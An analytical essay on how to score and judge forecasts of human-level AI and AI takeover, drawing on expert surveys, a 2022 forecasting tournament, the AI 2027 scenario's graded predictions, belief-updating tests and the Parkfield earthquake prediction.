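Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 failed predictions by 29 people. Some are less clear-cut failures than Simon's. Alan Turing's forecast depended on how much memory computers would have, Marvin Minsky disputed the quotation a magazine attributed to him, and Shane Legg gave a most likely year, not a deadline. The list also can't show how often AI predictions fail, because it leaves out everyone who was right.

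### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a poll with the median expert's answer.

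The choice between these rules can change the recorded date considerably. Armstrong would have recorded Hinton's "5 to 20 years" as 2035, about 12 years after the interview, if he had treated it as a range, and as 2043 if he had treated it as a deadline.

Forecasters often predict that AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The pattern was similar for the 15 predictions that had already failed. A judge could mark those 15 as wrong because their dates had passed and nobody had built anything close to human-level AI.

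One cynical explanation is that researchers predict AI in about 20 years because that is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too late for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their current careers. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 predictions and rejected it because only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

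The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession:

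| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups seem to differ. Forecasters still often choose a date about 20 years away, though ordinary AI researchers do so less often than futurists.

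A forecast of "20 years" isn't always bad. It was clearly wrong in 1965, but anyone who made it in 2007 was naming 2027, which Lifland and colleagues now find plausible.

The early public predictions also give a misleading picture of what researchers believed. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who predict AI publicly give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The six public predictions made before 1980 probably also gave earlier dates for AI than those made afterward.

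In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected something like human-level AI to take 50 years or more. It still hadn't arrived by 2022, so the majority was right. Michie's poll included about ten times as many people as had made the early public predictions, but under Armstrong's rules a poll counts as one prediction.

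### The expert surveys

Later surveys asked for probabilities, which makes them easier to score once their dates arrive. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave AI a 50% chance of reaching high-level machine intelligence:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | about 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
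| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also reports a 90% chance by 2075. Its respondents and definition differed from those in the later surveys, so the jump to 2060 doesn't show that anyone became more sceptical. The 2016 survey had a response rate of 21%, so its results could be biased if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer.

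In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a new group about a slightly easier milestone, AI that can do almost all economically relevant tasks, and got a 50% date of 2060. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and that group's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers' opinion therefore looked stable from one survey to the next, even though the people who answered twice had moved their date back by 14 years, to a later year. The trend after that was toward earlier dates.

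The large change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 50% date moved 13 years closer, but Grace and colleagues report that the 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027. The 10% date will be the first that anyone can check, but if machines can't do every task by the end of 2027, that will hardly count against the surveyed researchers, who gave that outcome a 90% chance.

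The surveys' smaller milestones are already more informative. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to forecast 32 such milestones. The typical forecast for AI writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but chatbots could do this by 2023. Respondents expected machines to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop worker by the early 2020s, but robots still couldn't do this by then. These examples suggest that researchers underestimated progress with language and overestimated progress with physical work, though two milestones out of 32 can't establish a pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved many of their milestone dates substantially earlier.

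### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence on accuracy because its participants gave probabilities for many questions with fixed deadlines. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI reaching particular results. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth question was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what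 happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Evidence favours experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to one |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to one |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to one |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to one |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But the same advances in language models led to all four results, and if they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to three to one.

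Overall, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

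Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median participant was about as far ahead of the public as someone at the 50th percentile is ahead of someone at the 3rd. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

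The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Similarly, someone who always predicts "no takeover" will have a perfect record until the first takeover, so matching or beating other forecasters before then doesn't show any insight into the danger.

#### Risk estimates and accuracy

The two groups also disagreed about long-run risks from AI. In this table, a catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain:

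| Deadline | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants who were most accurate by 2025 did not agree about these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were good at the different skill of predicting other people's forecasts did give lower estimates.

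A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny and that community ties could explain the higher estimates.

The experts were volunteers and may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to another reader, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out during the tournament. Recruiting experts differently might have produced a different median estimate.

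A survey after the tournament asked for forecasts much like Hinton's second 50%, conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Extinction is narrower than takeover, but 1% is still far below 50%. If the superforecasters expected AGI much too late, correcting that error alone would raise their estimate of extinction only to about 1%. The benchmark results are weak evidence on whether that 1% is right.

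### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts made shortly before the event can be much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and they were unusually bullish. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for five tests:

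| Test | Subject | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. They were much better than the tournament's, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the survey looked only about a year ahead. OpenAI's o3 model also raised some scores early in the survey, before everyone had answered, and the organisers updated the reference figures only weeks later.

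The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside these tests. They underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

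There were also four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were:

| Area | Median probability of a higher rating | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Annulled, as OpenAI dropped the category | none |

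The respondents' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the respondents were badly calibrated. The outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models could do, which also makes the forecasts harder to judge.

Respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. So we can't use these results to decide whose forecast of the threshold event to trust.

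The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That makes 48% fully right, which would be impressive if the predictions were surprising but poor if they were obvious. Without probabilities for the predictions, nobody can say how good the result is.

### The expert panel

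The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of the round that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

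OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the round closed, so AI met the forecast for 2030 about five years early. The error is less severe than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems at the time. Each problem was worth almost seven points, so the jump is weaker evidence of progress than the percentages suggest. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score, which will now be at least 33%.

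In February 2026 the institute published another round of forecasts, on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but a judge should in any case score the original probabilities instead of a summary.

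### AI 2027 against events

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a detailed scenario of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. That is high praise for a forecast, but it is one reader's impression, formed after the events, and nobody can turn it into a score.

*AI 2027* contains more numbers. In early 2026, its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace:

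| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | two versions | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The SWE-bench prediction was the worst of these. The score had started at 72%, so AI made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The overall figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the 65% figure is an average across categories.

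The time horizon forecast has two grades because the original graph contained a mistake. Progress almost exactly matched a central path from the authors' model but was much slower than the published graph showed. The lower grade seems fairer for the forecast, because readers saw the graph, but the higher grade is better evidence about the model.

The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. Some are so loose that they are hard to dispute. In one passage, for example, companies update their models "frequently". A reader who had first taken this to mean daily or weekly gave it a B or B-minus and pointed out that the authors had never defined the word.

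In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. AI had not necessarily caught up, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, which had been among the worst misses. They also found new errors. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

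Several predictions for the end of 2026 can soon be checked, including that the leading company will have $55 billion in annual revenue and be worth $2.5 trillion. Others are that AI will make software research 1.9 times as productive and have a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% reliability.

In both reviews, AI's effect on research was far behind schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 put it five months ahead of the scenario. The new figure is very uncertain and measures something slightly different. A grade for this part of the scenario could therefore change from poor to excellent within three months, mostly because of one report.

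### How the authors changed their dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of two authors' median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 entries below apply the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported that month:

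| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts gave much later dates. The history gives his forecast as 2070 in 2018 and 2030 in November 2020, but the 2070 date is a rough guess based on his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Lifland moved his date closer in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. The tournament's participants later made the same error.

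In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. Some exaggerated the change by comparing the year he had previously considered most likely, 2027, with a new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Some of the revisions came from new estimates of METR's time horizons. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5 months. The horizon grows about 4.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 5.5 months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. A year's data should easily separate these forecasts, if METR can still measure the horizon.

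By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also had a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to the Automated Coder. The gain is the speed-up minus one, so it has to grow from one to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or until May 2028. The same calculation predicts a threefold speed-up by January 2027 and a fivefold one by June. But people disagree about the starting point. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold. Anyone judging the forecast would need to know which kind of measurement counts.

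The authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August were further apart:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters clarified that these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had already assumed this, but the project's documents had implied the opposite. Anyone scoring the older forecasts therefore has to decide whether a government slowdown would have made them wrong or void.

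In November all the authors moved their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, to 2027, so Lifland had brought his expectations forward by more than two years in three months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. Mowshowitz links the wave of revisions to METR's report on Anthropic. If the forecasters were reacting to the same report, their revisions are not independent evidence that it is right.

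### Direction and calibration

A forecast's median can be too early or too late without the forecast being badly calibrated. Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2028. The combined forecast from the 2022 survey had a median of 2060, which would be 32 years too late. But it also gave a 10% chance by 2029, so the chance by the end of 2028 was slightly lower. An event that unlikely would be surprising, but it wouldn't prove the probabilities wrong.

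If the Automated Coder arrives in 2032, Kokotajlo's median will have been about four years too early and Lifland's about two. The date will be well inside Lifland's 80% range, which runs from June 2027 to October 2070, but outside Kokotajlo's, which ends in April 2030. Kokotajlo takes a bigger risk by giving a narrower range, so he deserves more credit if the event falls inside it.

Past AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Among the best-known public predictions from before about 2010, those whose deadlines have passed were too early. Since then, AI has often reached test scores sooner than forecasters expected, especially when they were forecasting more than a year ahead. But *AI 2027* was too early on several measures, and the 2016 survey was too early about laundry. A judge therefore shouldn't move every new AI forecast forward or back by a fixed number of years.

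There is much less evidence about calibration. Simon gave no probability, so we can't tell from his failed forecast whether he was right as often as he expected. The tournament's experts gave four AI results an average probability of about 25%, and all four happened. Testing the experts' calibration would require looking at every forecast near 25%, including those for events that didn't happen, because picking out four surprises makes any forecaster look badly calibrated. It would also require many more than four forecasts, and they couldn't all depend on the same advances in AI.

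### What benchmark forecasts leave untested

No forecast of AI takeover has resolved to "yes", so forecasters have no earlier takeovers from which to extend a trend. Forecasters who are good at predicting test scores can work from earlier scores, and in the tournament, extending the trend worked better than most people's judgement. Predicting a takeover also requires judgements about what goals AI systems will have, how well people can control them and how governments will react, none of which a mathematics test measures.

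More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some could distinguish between the two groups' forecasts much better than others. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. Another is whether AI will have caused a catastrophe by 2030, to which the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance and the experts 0.35%. If there is no catastrophe, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to one.

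## Judging revisions and a forecaster's wider record

A judge can start checking a forecaster long before 2030, even if no catastrophe has occurred. Each time the forecaster updates her number or leaves it unchanged, the judge can ask whether the new forecast is consistent with the old one.

### How a forecast should fall as the years pass

The straight-line curve spreads a 50% chance evenly over December 2028 to December 2043. If AI has not surpassed human intelligence by year 10, a sixth of the total probability belonged to dates that have now passed. The rest of the window had a third of the total, and five-sixths is left, so the chance of an arrival by December 2043 is now 1/3 divided by 5/6, or 40%. By year 15 it is 25%. For any curve, if nothing has happened by year *t*,

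chance in the rest of the window = [F(20) − F(*t*)] / [1 − F(*t*)]

The other three curves from earlier also give 50% by December 2043, but they fall at very different speeds:

| Curve | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Constant hazard | 41% | 29% | 16% | 0% |
| Soon or not at all | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late and accelerating | 50% | 49% | 41% | 0% |

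Someone who expects slow progress that speeds up can reasonably stay near 50% for ten years. On the straight-line curve, however, the probability of an arrival by December 2043 has fallen to 40% at year 10, so a forecaster who still gives 50% must have learned something that favours an arrival by 1.5 to one. She would need evidence of three to one at year 15, and of 7.5 to one at year 18, when the curve gives 12%. She may well have such evidence, but she should be able to say what it is.

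Often forecasters move the deadline instead. Someone who said "50% in 5 to 20 years" in December 2023 and repeats it in December 2033 has issued a new forecast, for December 2038 to December 2053. If she still spreads the probability evenly across the window, she now gives an arrival by December 2043 a 17% chance, though her first forecast implied 40% given no arrival by December 2033. She needs new evidence to justify such a large change, even though her wording is the same. A judge should keep both forecasts and score each against its own window.

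A forecaster can honestly repeat "50% within 20 years" every year until AI arrives if she thinks the annual hazard is always 3.4%. Her probability that AI arrives by December 2043 still falls, to 29% by year 10, and a judge can check that it does. She can use this defence only if her original forecast gave enough probability to dates after 2043.

### Testing how much a forecast moves

Forecasts also change because of news, and a judge may not know how much a new model or a safety incident should matter. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, propose a test that works without this knowledge. The uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement of a series of forecasts is the sum of the squared changes. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in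 uncertainty. If the question eventually resolves, total movement should therefore average the uncertainty of the first forecast.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, a total movement of 0.3125. The average of these two movements is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

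The general proof is short. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

As with indicators, a consistent forecaster's possible changes cancel out on average. So *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Now suppose someone's probability of takeover by a fixed date goes 50%, 20%, 50%, 15%, 50%:

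| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.0900 | −0.0900 | 0.180 |
| 50% to 15% | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 15% to 50% | 0.1225 | −0.1225 | 0.245 |
| Total | 0.4250 | 0 | 0.425 |

She has changed her mind four times and is as uncertain as when she started. This suggests that she overreacts to each piece of news but doesn't prove it, because the equality holds on average and not for every series. In the 2019 working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin describe a perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 50% and receives two clues, each with a 75% chance of pointing the right way. Three times in eight, the clues conflict and she returns to 50%, so her forecast has moved but her uncertainty hasn't fallen.

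For a question that starts at 50% and resolves, they prove that a consistent forecaster's movement exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their calculations suggest the true 5% limit is about 1.31. If the takeover question resolved now, the last jump would add 0.25 and bring her total to 0.675, about half of 1.31. Her forecast would have to go from 50% to 20% and back about six times before the outcome for the total to exceed 1.31.

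Too little movement in one series is even weaker evidence of a mistake. On the straight-line curve, if the only news is that AI hasn't arrived yet, yearly updates lower the forecast from 50% to 0% in small steps, and the total movement is only 0.02. That is far below 0.25 even though she has done nothing wrong. If AI had arrived, her forecast would have jumped to 100%, and total movement in those cases averages 0.48.

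The test is more useful with many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast more often than average. Excess movement therefore seems to be a personal habit, and a judge could look for it in a takeover forecaster's other forecasts, such as those on elections or AI benchmarks, where there is more data. The test can also detect too little movement. A baseball website's algorithm for predicting winners moved its forecasts about 7% less than it should have.

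A forecaster can pass this test while being badly wrong. If she ignores all news and says 50% every year until the question resolves, her movement is exactly 0.25. The judge needs the table of falling probabilities to catch her. The test also only works for the probability of a fixed event, so it can't judge people who report dates, as many AI forecasters do. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the judge doesn't know how uncertain a forecaster was, any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some consistent forecaster.

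### How many outcomes a judge needs

A judge needs many outcomes to test whether a forecaster's probabilities match reality. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 23 independent events, and the judge decides to reject her claim if seven or fewer happen. If her 50% is right, she will fail this test about 5% of the time. If such events really happen 25% of the time, she will fail it 80% of the time. With fewer than 23 events, the judge can't reject a correct claim this rarely and also catch the wrong one this often. Distinguishing a claimed 50% from a true 40% as reliably takes about 150 events.

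If a hundred experts forecast the probability of a takeover by 2043, all their forecasts will be scored against the same single outcome. The expert who gave the highest probability will score best if a takeover happens, and the one who gave the lowest will score best if it doesn't, so the scores won't show whose probability was reasonable.

Separate questions about AI help less than their number suggests, because the same advances affect many of them. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation *r*, then *n* questions are worth about

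*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions are worth 4.8, and no number of extra questions can bring the total above five. The judge needs questions about different things, but then she has to assume that skill carries over from one subject to another.

Long-range questions are even scarcer. The 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025 tested forecasts made less than three years earlier. One user found only eight questions on which Metaculus's forecasts from five years before resolution could be scored. Metaculus opened in 2015, so nobody can finish scoring a 20-year forecast made there until at least 2035.

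### A wide window that could fail

Earthquake scientists once made a long-range forecast bold enough for a single outcome to test it. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield, a small town in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 W. H. Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted the next one for around 1988, with a 95% chance of it coming before January 1993. The US Geological Survey (USGS) describes the forecast as unusually precise and confident. The agency and the state of California installed instruments throughout the area to record the earthquake.

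The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It had the predicted size and broke the same section of the fault, but *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), says the timing "clearly failed". Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the earthquake also differed in character from the predicted one, and that a simple model in which earthquakes strike by chance would have led people to expect an earthquake like the 2004 one.

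Bakun and Lindh's forecast scored 0.90 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, because no earthquake came before the deadline. Any 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so they risked a much worse score than Hinton does with his 50%. Compared with a rival who said 50%, an earthquake in time would have favoured Bakun and Lindh by 1.9 to one, while its absence favoured the rival by ten to one. Even so, one miss can't show that they were badly calibrated, since one in twenty well-calibrated 95% forecasts should fail.

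The miss is stronger evidence about their model, which assumed that the fault loads steadily and releases the same amount of energy each time. An official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), concluded that the forecast should have included the chance that this model was wrong. Suppose Bakun and Lindh had been 70% sure of the model and had expected a 10% chance of an earthquake each year if it was wrong. Their forecast for the eight years would have been 84% instead of 95%. When no earthquake came, their confidence in the model should have dropped from 70% to 21%. According to the review, later estimates that took the quiet years into account clustered around 10% a year. At that rate, there was a 29% chance of a wait at least as long as the one from January 1993 to September 2004, so the delay was not very surprising.

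Critics didn't have to wait for the deadline either, because Bakun and Lindh had published their reasoning. To get such a narrow window, they had treated the 1934 earthquake as an early exception. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected that they had left it out because it didn't fit, and that less contrived explanations were available. He also pointed out that their 95% range allowed for an earthquake before 1985, which they already knew hadn't happened. With that corrected, the window closed in October 1991. Measurements then showed that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had moved the ground by different amounts, which directly contradicted the model. Hinton gave no model in his interview from which his two 50% figures follow, so critics can't examine the reasoning behind them in this way.

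A forecaster can respond to a miss by making the model more flexible. Jackson and Kagan warn that later versions of the Parkfield model have more adjustable parameters and are therefore harder to refute. An AI forecaster who adds exceptions after each missed date also makes the forecast harder to refute.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate it from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but there is no such theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record, but no forecaster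 has a relevant record on extinction. They add that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts people's freedom, which a probability without a basis doesn't provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting very unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. This assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 140,000 would be enough for the log score, or 1,400 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Even those numbers are unattainable for extinction. But the argument applies to tiny probabilities, not to Hinton's 50%. A judge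 could distinguish a claimed 10% from a true 1% with 46 independent events. The obstacle for takeover is that there aren't even two events of the right kind.

Their claim that the log score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, her best report is the average, 5.05%. That is about half the high figure and about 50 times the low one, but it is her actual probability, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated her forecast.

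#### The replies

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, as when Narayanan and Kapoor consider policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". She also values the record of how forecasts change. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident denials. Russia invaded on 24 February. The movement across those readings and the outcome is 0.16, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.22, so the movement test gives no reason for suspicion.

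Numbers also let anyone find contradictions in a forecast right away, as one of her own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had said "negligible" and "more worried".

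Hickman also suggests trusting people who have been right about the pace of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of capabilities, where it is reasonable. That record supports a takeover forecast much less, because people who agree about capabilities can still disagree a hundredfold about the consequences.

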